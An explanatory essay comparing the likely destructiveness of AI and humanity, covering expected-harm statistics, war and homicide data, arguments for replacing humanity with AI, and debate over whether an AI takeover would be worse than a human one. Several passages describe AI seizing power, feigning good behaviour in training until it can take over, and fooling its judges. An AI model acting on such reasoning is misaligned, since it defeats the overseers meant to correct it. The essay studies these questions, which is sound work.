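# Would AI Be Less Destructive Than Humanity? The Evidence and How the Odds Are Estimated

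## What it means to be less destructive, and what a probability of it would be

Writers have long disagreed about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would do less harm than humanity. Some note that people wage war, drive other species to extinction and keep nuclear weapons ready for use, and infer that AI would do less damage in their place. Others expect AI to do far more damage, up to the death of everyone.

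In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts both statements but worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

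None of this settles whether AI would be less destructive than humanity. Hubinger's number is for a single event, with no matching estimate for humans, and Franzen ranks two dangers that both involve AI. Forecasters have published many probabilities of extinction, catastrophe and takeover, but apparently none for the comparison itself. To estimate one, they would first have to define destructiveness as an amount of serious harm in a stated unit, such as human deaths, species lost or broken rules. They would also have to choose which AI to compare with which people, over what period, and whom to hold responsible when a person does harm with an AI's help, and some of these choices reverse the answer.

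### Four comparisons

The narrowest comparison sets one AI decision against one human decision in the same situation. A researcher gives the same dilemma to volunteers and to a language model (an AI system that learns from text, answers prompts and can act as an agent), then counts how often each picks the harmful option. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's model Claude is probably more altruistic than the median Western person in simulations of this kind. But the situation is rarely quite the same for people and models. The commenter added that the models have nothing at stake, because they cannot earn or lose money and would have no use for it. Some of their apparent generosity may come from that.

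A second comparison is between AI systems in use and people doing the same work, such as driving or writing software. The two groups do different amounts of work, so the fair measure is harm per mile or per program. Employers also affect how much harm is done. Another commenter in that discussion likened AI systems to restaurant chains, which often treat customers better than a lone proprietor does because they have more reputation to lose. An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Unlike a thousand human drivers, who make different mistakes, a thousand copies of one model share its flaws and may all fail on the same day.

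*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a takeover by AI with a takeover by a person or small group using AI, where takeover means seizing decisive control over the world. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, but gives no number for how likely that is. Neither the AI nor the person in this comparison is typical, because an AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed at least in part, and a person who would seize the world is probably less moral than most. The good behaviour of today's chatbots is therefore limited evidence of how an AI would rule, just as the decency of most people is limited evidence of how a dictator would.

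"Ruled by people" is vague. It covers both a usurper and an elected government, and AI could compare well with the first and badly with the second. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that we need to define AI empowerment and human disempowerment before we estimate how likely a takeover is. If AI systems ran most companies and ministries while people still voted, two careful forecasters could disagree about whether a takeover had happened.

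The last comparison is about whether a future in which AI has replaced humanity would be worth as much as a human one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* takes the standpoint of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, regardless of who has it. On that view, AIs that do not share human preferences might do as well as people or better, since few people are utilitarians, AIs may be conscious, and AIs learn moral concepts from human data. A commenter replied that most value will come from beings who deliberately try to create it, and expected thoughtful humans to agree with one another about what is valuable more than AIs would agree with them. Both sides measure the good created, while the other three comparisons measure the harm done. A total utilitarian could therefore count the death of every living person as a small loss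 relative to the total well-being at stake.

### The unit of harm

Even human deaths, which seem the simplest unit, need a definition. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an openly speculative set of guesses, assumes that misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals or conduct differ from what their makers intended) have seized effectively all power. It puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. The count includes people whom an AI alters without their consent until they are in effect someone else, and excludes people who agree to continue as digital copies, so a plain count of bodies would give a different figure.

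Counting harm to animals makes humanity look worse, because people raise and slaughter animals for food and AI doesn't need meat. An AI that ended animal farming by killing farmers would do well on this measure but terribly on one that counts harm to humans.

In *Good News for Earth*, Revkin offers the hopeful hypothesis that a powerful AI would have an interest in keeping the planet diverse, with humans among the conserved species, because AI needs energy and information and a living planet holds more information than a dead one. The argument depends on living nature supplying something that an AI could not get more easily from records and samples. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive, which might house them in a shelter while its industrial expansion boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. Such an AI might kill few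 humans but wipe out most other species. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, but preserving only the people would take even less.

Destructiveness is hardest to measure by how much of the future is lost. Even a takeover that killed nobody would leave humanity without power, and probably with a much worse future. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how different this is from extinction. One thought that keeping a population alive but powerless under a tyrant would be ethically close to extinction. Another answered that people under a tyrant may one day get free, whereas extinction permanently ends that chance. The worst human rulers are about as destructive as an AI that kills everyone on the first view, but not on the second.

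### Who answers for harm done with AI

How the same deaths are divided between people and AI depends on the rule for assigning blame. In a hypothetical year, people without AI cause 70 deaths, people using AI cause 25, and AI systems acting against their instructions cause 5. If the 25 deaths count against the users, the totals are 95 for people and 5 for AI. If they count against AI, the totals are 70 and 30. A third rule counts against AI only those of the 25 that would not have happened without it. If there were 10 of those, the totals are 85 and 15.

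A column in the Cyprus Mail (2026) applies the first rule to today's systems. It argues that people set the objectives and that present AI has no free will, so AI is not responsible for its actions. The column relies largely on ChatGPT's answers about itself, which are weak evidence, but the point about objectives does not depend on them. It also says that a future, more autonomous AI could go rogue if people set its objectives too loosely. Attributing even that harm to the people who built the system would make every AI harm a human harm as well, so AI could never be the more destructive of the two.

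European law spreads the duty among people and firms. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires companies that provide AI systems to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. That is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it doesn't settle how to divide a death toll between humans and machines. The clearest practice is to report misuse separately. Work on takeover already comes close to this. Davidson counts a coup by a person with AI's help as human takeover, and the fatality estimates above exclude AIs that a human group controls.

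### The basic terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. On one common reading, that person should be willing to pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. Philosophers dispute what such a number means for an unprecedented event.

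A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. If it rained on 90 of the last 360 days, the base rate of rain is 25%. A different reference class, such as last July alone, could give a different rate. No AI has ever taken over the world, so Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gathered reference classes of other events to which extinction or takeover by AI might plausibly belong. Freitas-Groff offers the resulting rates as a starting point for judgement.

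A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The 25% chance of extinction mentioned earlier is conditional on a takeover. If, for illustration, the chance of a takeover were 20%, the chance of extinction by that route would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. Quoting the 25% without its condition would then overstate that risk fivefold.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, is an expected harm of 10 deaths. The AI Act uses a related concept, risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying that the two are multiplied.

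Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain and sees rain on 30% of the days with that forecast. Checking calibration requires many forecasts of the same kind, which are not available for world takeover.

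Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the model that links them or their probabilities. The definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate assessment body, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). The team that wrote the panel's 2000 emissions scenarios, for example, resisted pressure to attach probabilities to them and insisted that doing so would mislead. Comparing AI with humanity involves all of these disagreements, and the dispute over units is a disagreement about value.

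### Probably less destructive, but worse in expectation

Suppose that over some period people are certain to cause 1 unit of harm, while AI in the same position has a 90% chance of causing 0.1 units and a 10% chance of causing 100 units. AI would then have a 90% chance of causing less harm than people, but its expected harm would be about 10 times theirs.

| Case | Probability | Harm by people | Harm by AI | AI harm × probability |
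|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns out well | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| AI turns out badly | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Expected harm | | 1 | 10.09 | |

AI does less harm than people in the first case, so the probability that it is less destructive is 90%. Its expected harm is still 10.09 units, about ten times the human figure. If A is the harm AI does and H is the harm people do, the first measure is P(A < H), the probability that A is smaller than H, and the second compares the expected harms, E[A] and E[H].

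P(A < H) doesn't measure how much worse the bad case is. If the bad case caused 2 units of harm instead of 100, the probability would stay at 90%, but AI's expected harm would fall to 0.29 units, well below humanity's 1 unit. If the bad case caused 100 units, its probability would have to be below about 0.9% for AI's expected harm to be less than 1, so the probability that AI is less destructive would have to be above 99%.

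An AI could also have a lower expected harm than people and still probably be more destructive. If it caused 1.05 units with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, its expected harm would be 0.945, compared with 1 for people. In reality, human harm is uncertain too, since people could start a nuclear war. If people had a one-in-ten chance of causing about 92 units instead of 1, the two expected harms in the table would be equal, and AI would still be less destructive with probability 90%.

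Taleb tells of a trader who said the market would probably rise but had bet on a fall. His manager was furious, but the trader had not contradicted himself, because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large. People often make the manager's mistake in public debate about AI. One reader on LessWrong said that people took the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* to mean that human takeover would be worse in expectation. "Might be worse" means only that there is some real chance of it, and the same reader thought the arguments in the text suggested that human takeover would be better in expectation. Hubinger's estimate can be misread in a similar way. A 10% chance of extinction means that AI will probably not kill everyone, but in a world of about 8 billion people it also means 800 million expected deaths.

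Many studies define "catastrophe" by a threshold, commonly the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, but the probability of crossing that threshold doesn't determine the expected harm. Taleb shows that multiplying the threshold by the probability gives nearly the right figure for a distant threshold when extremes are very rare, as under a bell curve, but one that is far too low when harm follows a power law, in which extremes are far more common. For a power law with exponent α, the true figure is larger by a factor that approaches α/(α − 1), or about 7.7 when α is 1.15. With a 10% threshold, the factor cannot exceed ten, because deaths cannot exceed the whole population. Two forecasters who both give catastrophe a 5% chance could therefore have expected death tolls from catastrophe anywhere between 0.5% and 5% of humanity, after weighting by that chance.

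## The record of human destruction and the argument for replacing people

Human harm is easier to measure than the harm AI might do, because it has already happened and people have counted much of it. Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), whose figures go back to 1946, puts deaths in organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600. Its total for 2024 was 187,000, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026).

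About 153,600 of the 2025 deaths occurred in conflicts involving at least one state, and 14,500 in fights between other groups, such as Mexican drug cartels. The remaining 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, the programme's term for attacks on civilians, including genocide, by a state or an organised group. These deaths rose more than fivefold in a year, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and reached their highest level since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide.

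Not every count shows that rise. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2024. The UN figure has a different scope. It includes civilians killed in the fighting as well as those who were targeted, but only direct deaths that UN staff could document in 20 of the deadliest conflicts. The staff could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians. Totals can differ even when they come from the same data. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses Uppsala's figures and arrives at more than 255,000 deaths for 2025. None of these counts includes people who die of hunger or disease because of a war.

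Homicide usually kills more people than organised violence does. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates about 458,000 homicides in 2021, slightly above the usual 400,000 to 450,000 a year. The UN Statistics Division gives a rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people for 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the 2024 rate comes to about 420,000 deaths.

Adding deaths from organised violence brings the yearly total to roughly 660,000, slightly more than 1% of the about 60 million people who die each year. This total probably counts some deaths twice. The official definition of homicide in Our World in Data's *Homicides* (2026) covers any unlawful killing with intent to kill or seriously injure, including terrorist killings, so a cartel murder could appear in both datasets.

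### People compared with other mammals

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) examines whether humans are unusually violent. It uses causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present, to calculate the percentage of deaths in each caused by members of the same species. The human figure includes deaths from war, homicide, infanticide and execution.

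The average for mammals was 0.30%. The researchers then estimated the percentage expected in humans based only on their place in the mammal family tree. Related species tend to have similar levels of lethal violence, so a statistical model can predict the level in one species from the levels in its relatives. The prediction for humans was 2%, almost seven times the mammal average. It was 1.9% without social life and territory in the model and 2.1% with them, because mammals that live in groups or defend territory kill one another more.

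| Group | Deaths due to the same species |
|---|---|
| All mammals, average | 0.30% |
| Ancestor of the primates, inferred | 2.3% |
| Ancestor of the apes, inferred | 1.8% |
| Humans, predicted from the family tree | 2.0% |
| Humans today, rough sum of the figures above | about 1% |

People in prehistoric bands and tribes killed one another about as often as the model predicted. They killed one another more often in most later historical periods, and less often in state societies. Humans are far from the most violent mammals on this measure. A chart reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) ranks meerkats highest, with over 19% killed by other meerkats.

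The historical figures are rough. Many fatal injuries leave no mark on bone, which would make ancient violence look rarer than it was. Excavated battlefields would make it look more common. Gómez and colleagues checked for both biases and still found the same pattern, but with wide variation within each period. Their measure also omits the harm a species does to other species.

### Why average war deaths mislead

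The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths. Without it, conflicts involving states would have killed about 58,900. Over longer periods, deaths are much more concentrated in the largest wars. The Second World War killed between 50 and 80 million people, and organised violence at the 2025 rate would take 200 to 330 years to kill as many.

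An average death toll calculated over a period without a huge war can be far too low. If 99 wars in 100 kill 10,000 people each and the other one kills 50 million, the true average is about 510,000 deaths per war. But a historian who looks at 50 wars has about a 60% chance of finding none of the huge ones, and would then put the average at 10,000, about 50 times too low.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for this with data on wars over the past 2,000 years. The standard mathematics of extreme events assumes no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore converted the death tolls to a scale with no limit, estimated the pattern of extremes there, and converted the result back into deaths. A function such as −H × ln(1 − y/H) can do the first conversion, where y is the death toll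 and H is the world's population. With 8 billion people alive, it leaves a toll of 10 million almost unchanged but turns 7.9 billion into about 35 billion.

Their estimate of the average toll of large wars was considerably higher than the recorded average. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in *No peace in our time?*, put the true average at no less than three times the recorded one. The size of this correction is much less certain than its direction, because it depends on how well the model describes wars larger than any yet fought.

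### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has become less common. *What's really happening to global violence rates?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) summarises his two trends concerning war. The "long peace" is the decline in conflict between nations since 1946, and the "new peace" is the spread of that decline to more of the world.

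Cirillo and Taleb found no particular trend in the time between very large wars, and in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* they called the thesis of a long peace statistically invalid. Eight decades without a war on the scale of the Second World War are weak evidence that such wars have become less likely. If they broke out at random, once a century on average, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none in 80 years. If the rate had halved to once in two centuries, the chance would be 67%, only about one and a half times as high.

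By the same arithmetic, a real decline could easily go undetected in a record this short, so the critics' failure to find a trend does not show that there is none.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly wars become once they begin. He found that the rate at which states start conflicts had fallen since the end of the Cold War, after a long rise, but saw no sign that wars had become less deadly. So Pinker could be right that conflict has become rarer, even if Cirillo and Taleb are also right that the worst case is as bad as ever, or worse now that some states have nuclear weapons.

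Spagat, in a talk on the dispute, points out that war is only part of Pinker's case, much of which would hold even if the claim about war were wrong. The fall in homicide since 2015 fits that case better than recent wars do. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023, and 65 conflicts involving states in all, both the highest totals in its data. Most of these conflicts are small, though, and are weak evidence about the chance of a very large war. Anyone estimating humanity's expected harm has to include that chance whether or not ordinary wars are becoming rarer.

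### Nuclear restraint and near misses

The human record includes restraint as well as killing. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The United States lost a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, and neither used its nuclear weapons.

The world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, the captain wanted to fire it and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In each case one person's judgement may have prevented a nuclear war, but people had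 built the weapons and deployed them in a way that let one mistake set them off.

Eighty-one years without nuclear use rule out only a high yearly risk. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear use would be 44%. At 3.6%, it would still be 5%, so a statistician could not confidently exclude that rate. Over a century, a constant 1% yearly risk gives a 63% chance of at least one use. Expert forecasters still take the possibility of a nuclear catastrophe seriously.

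### Harm to other species

The numbers are much larger for animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is over 100,000 animals for each person who dies by human violence. Fishing probably kills more than a trillion fish a year, though researchers have to estimate the number because fleets report their catch by weight.

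Species losses are harder to count. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500, while the UN's 2019 biodiversity assessment estimated that about a million are under threat. The gap is so wide partly because many threatened species may yet survive, and partly because scientists have never described most species, which can disappear unnoticed. The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* (2026) reports that extinction risk is worsening across all species groups.

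### The argument for replacement

The philosopher Eric Dietrich starts from this damage to other species in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007). He calls humanity an extinction event, comparable to an asteroid, and cites biologists who thought that up to 20% of living species could disappear within 30 years. Nineteen of those years have passed, and confirmed extinctions are far below that level, although the list is incomplete. Dietrich's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people are causing extinctions on a large scale, which is well supported.

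Dietrich next argues that murder, rape, child abuse and racism fall within the normal range of human behaviour and that evolution explains much of this behaviour, so education will either fail or require draconian measures. He concludes that people should build machines with what is good in humanity and without the inherited urge to do harm, and then let themselves die out. He thinks this is feasible because he believes the mind runs on algorithms. Once scientists find them, he says, engineers could remove at least some of the parts that make people behave abominably. He admits that some of the machines would be bad or defective and that the others would have to deal with them.

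The evolutionary step in the argument is weak. Gómez and colleagues found that humans inherited a tendency to violence, but also that its level changed greatly with how people organised their societies. In Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*, Gómez said that evolutionary history is "not a total straitjacket". Homicide rates still vary widely within our species. In 2024 the rate was 19.3 per 100,000 people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia. If institutions can make that much difference, replacing humanity is not the only way to reduce the harm it does.

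Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes a more careful argument that does not depend on people being destructive. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices, such as cruelty and arbitrary prejudice.

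Shiller adds the principle that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even if this changes who those future beings are. He supports it by comparing it to a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. For instance, continuing to heat the planet for profit would be wrong, even though different people will be born as a result. Shiller sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse while rejecting a duty to make it better.

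He also argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the land and energy that support them could support artificial beings with better lives. He concludes that people should bring about their own extinction, but slowly and without force, for example by having fewer children in each generation.

Shiller considers the objection that medicine and genetics could improve people instead of replacing them. He replies that building new minds well will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and that people would still need a lot of land and food. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more varied and that a small human population might remain. He also accepts that a sceptic could take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

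How destructive Shiller's plan would be depends on what is counted. It would end humanity but score zero on a count of people killed. In a footnote, he says it is about equally plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free resources for artificial beings. That would be the worst possible result on a count of species lost. Dietrich wants machines that let the rest of the world live in peace, so his reasons for replacing people are partly incompatible with Shiller's.

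In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose artificial successors only as a precaution. If runaway climate change or a pandemic were about to destroy humanity, the successors could preserve some of what people value. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that an AI that wiped out humanity might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor.

A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, disputes both the insurance and that last suggestion. A rogue superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people and no longer under their control) might block the successors, perhaps to take the computing power they needed. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. But a network strong enough to protect itself could presumably protect people too, and then humanity would not need replacing.

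The reply also argues that a rogue AI is unlikely to be a worthy successor. In the standard scenarios, it is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Even friendly successors might have little value if they weren't conscious. According to the reply, few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played chess or the piano brilliantly. The case for successors would be much stronger if they had experiences of their own.

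### Who defends replacement now

The idea now has supporters in the technology industry. In the May 2026 Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes them as "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people died out. Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", organised by the market researcher Dan Faggella, as did employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attending doesn't mean they supported the idea, though Faggella told a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that most of the room disagreed.

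Samuel also includes effective accelerationism, whose members want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement. Another sympathiser is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children, whom parents should not expect to switch off, and said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

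Several similar views are easily confused with this one. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley want "posthumans" to replace our species, but don't want the replacements to be AIs that are separate from us. According to Torres, they hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. The developer considers this better than everyone dying, but it is not the outcome he prefers.

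Some statements are ambiguous. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species that exists to start up its successor. Many readers took this as support for replacing humanity, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May that his company wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them".

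Faggella's case depends less on humanity's record of destruction than Dietrich's does. He describes humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggests that AI might carry it further and have experiences better than any that people can imagine. This is a claim about how much good AI could create, and it could be true even of an AI that did enormous harm while creating it.

### Why a bad human record is not enough

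The human record alone cannot support Dietrich's conclusion, because the probability that AI is less destructive depends on how much harm AI would do as well as how much people do. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to cause 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 units of harm. If people cause 0.5 units, AI has a 25% chance of doing less harm than they do. If people cause 2 units, the chance rises to 50%. If they cause 5 units, it stays at 50%, because AI would still do more harm in the 10-unit and 100-unit cases.

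That example treats the two amounts as unrelated, but they are probably related, because people build AI systems, choose their goals and write most of the text from which language models learn. If an AI's harm, A, were always a fixed multiple k of the human amount, H, AI would be less destructive only if k were below 1, no matter how bad the human record is.

Dietrich gets a low value for A by assuming that engineers can find and remove the harmful parts of the mind, and Shiller gets one by assuming that human vices will be comparatively easy to leave out. Both compare actual people with the machines that designers hope to build. A fair comparison would use the machines that actually result, including the defective ones Dietrich mentions, some of which might be too powerful for the others to stop.

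Dietrich's low opinion of people also counts against his plan, because the worse people are, the less reason there is to trust them to carry it out. He thinks they are too corrupt to improve themselves through education, yet he relies on them to build machines better than themselves and to test those machines honestly before giving up control.

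## Arguments about AI in control compared with people in control

Dietrich wanted designers to leave the urge to do harm out of their machines. Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thinks ordinary AI training may already do part of this. This is one reason he suspects that an AI that took over the world would rule less badly than a person who did. Other researchers have disputed nearly every step of his argument.

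### How people and AI learn to behave

Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. People still often benefit from selfishness, because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. A language model also first learns from text that contains plenty of selfishness and cruelty, but its developers then train it further, rewarding answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. They can record everything the model does and monitor much of its reasoning. Davidson concludes that an AI gains less from behaving badly than a person does, and that nothing in human life matches how much an AI is rewarded for behaving well.

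A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought this was too hard on people, citing the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people propose an even split, so the commenter argued that evolution can't have produced only selfishness. Another commenter replied that fair splits are partly a product of culture in rich countries.

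A more serious weakness in the account of AI training is that developers reward the appearance of good behaviour, so a model that fools its judges gets as much reward as one that does the job well. Davidson accepts this and expects the incentive to deceive to grow as AI becomes more capable than the people judging it. He hopes developers can supervise each new system with the help of slightly weaker ones they already trust. One commenter doubted that any such arrangement would detect selfishness in an AI far more capable than people.

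Another objection is that an AI able to plan ahead would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour would protect it from correction until it had a chance to take over. If a kind AI and a patient, hostile one would each pass 99% of their tests, passing gives the developers no evidence of which one they have built. The objection applies only to an AI that understands its training well enough to plan around it, but an AI capable of taking over the world would probably understand it that well.

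People on LessWrong also argued about whether Claude's kindness is real. One called Claude a character that the underlying system plays, and pointed out that users can get the same system to play a nasty one. Another answered that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. But nobody has seen how Claude behaves just after taking over the world, which is the situation that matters most here.

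### Training for success at tasks

Davidson's own main concern is that future AI will learn less from judgements about good conduct and more from tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software or winning games. This training favours traits like making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with mostly these traits need not be cruel, but if it took over, it might use the world for something people would consider almost worthless.

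Davidson expects the mixture to vary by occupation. An AI counsellor would get a lot of training in kindness, while an AI engineer might get very little. To address this, he suggests training the engineer in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them as well as whether its code works.

In the discussion, Evan Hubinger agreed with Davidson, provided that giving an AI good values is easy. He thought it might be easy if developers kept to learning from text plus a little training on human judgements. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, which he thought would make an AI's values much harder to control. Developers have since moved firmly in that direction. Davidson asked whether harder training would make a takeover worse or only more likely, and Hubinger said it would do both. A third participant was more hopeful, arguing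 that developers who control the training data can still control the AI's values.

Rewarding results can also teach the wrong goal. In one case, researchers trained a system to spot tumours in photographs, but it learned to spot rulers instead, because doctors had often placed a ruler beside a tumour to show its size. Such a system can perform very well on photographs like these and still miss a tumour that has no ruler beside it.

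Davidson thinks AI would at least pursue goals that people can recognise, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines pick up. His critic on this point conceded that a wrongly learned goal, such as "find rulers", can still be one that people understand. But the critic expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, while admitting that this was only intuition. Another commenter offered indirect evidence. When researchers replace a component inside a neural network with one that does what their plain-language explanation says, the network often stops working properly, so the explanation must have missed something.

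### When only some would seize power

Even if AI is kinder than people on average, neither the AIs nor the people who would seize power are typical of their groups. Davidson thinks this selection could count against AI more than against people, because AI's values are harder to predict. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, also expects superintelligent AIs to vary more morally than people, with both better and worse ones, but offers no empirical evidence.

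As an invented example, suppose a score measures how good an agent's values are. People's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so AI is better on average but much less predictable. A randomly chosen AI has a 62% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person.

Now suppose that only agents scoring below −1 would seize power. That covers about 16% of people and 25% of AIs. On any bell curve, the lowest 16% average 1.53 spreads below the mean and the lowest 25% average 1.27 spreads below it. The average scores of those who take over are therefore:

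- people: 0 − (1 × 1.53) = about −1.5
- AI: 1 − (3 × 1.27) = about −2.8

The ranking has reversed. AI has the better average overall, but its outcomes vary so widely that those below the line are often far below it.

Davidson then corrects his own account, arguing that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law, other people's property and their freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An agent that had admirable goals but cared only about results might take over to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals.

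To put this into the calculation, suppose that the 16% of people and 25% of AIs who take over are those with the least respect for rules, and that this trait has a correlation of only 0.3 with good values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always go together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The selection effect then shrinks to 0.3 of its former size:

- people: 0 − (0.3 × 1 × 1.53) = about −0.46
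- AI: 1 − (0.3 × 3 × 1.27) = about −0.14

| Who takes over | Average for people | Average for AI | Chance that the AI has better values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| Only those with values below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 | 20% |
| Those who respect rules least, correlation 0.3 | −0.46 | −0.14 | 54% |

AI is slightly ahead again. With these numbers it stays ahead as long as the correlation is below about 0.44, and nobody has measured the correlation for an AI capable of taking over. In an earlier wording of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson said a takeover would suggest the developers' methods had failed completely. In the current version, he allows that the methods might have partly succeeded, giving the AI decent values but no aversion to seizing power. In the calculation, complete failure corresponds to a high correlation and partial success to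 a low one.

The result also depends on the starting averages. One commenter on LessWrong said that a takeover would hardly change his opinion of the AI, because he already expected any AI capable of it to have more or less random goals. This view implies a lower starting average for AI. With a correlation of 0.3, the AI average has to be above about 0.68 for the AI ruler to be better in expectation, so someone who expects random goals would expect the human ruler to be better.

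Selection may be much stronger among people than the example assumes. Very few people would try to seize the world, and Davidson expects them to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. If only one person in 1,000 would do it, the human average in the last row falls from −0.46 to about −1.0. A commenter noted that a person who stole a powerful AI by hacking into a company would probably be worse than someone the company had chosen to trust with it. Good security would therefore make the people who might take control better on average.

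Another participant argued that the useful comparison is between a world in which developers narrowly failed to control AI and one in which they narrowly succeeded. An AI that developers narrowly failed to control is more likely to have kept some human values than one whose training went completely wrong. That favours AI, but only for people deciding how much effort to put into a problem they have almost solved.

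### Cruelty, and the need for other people

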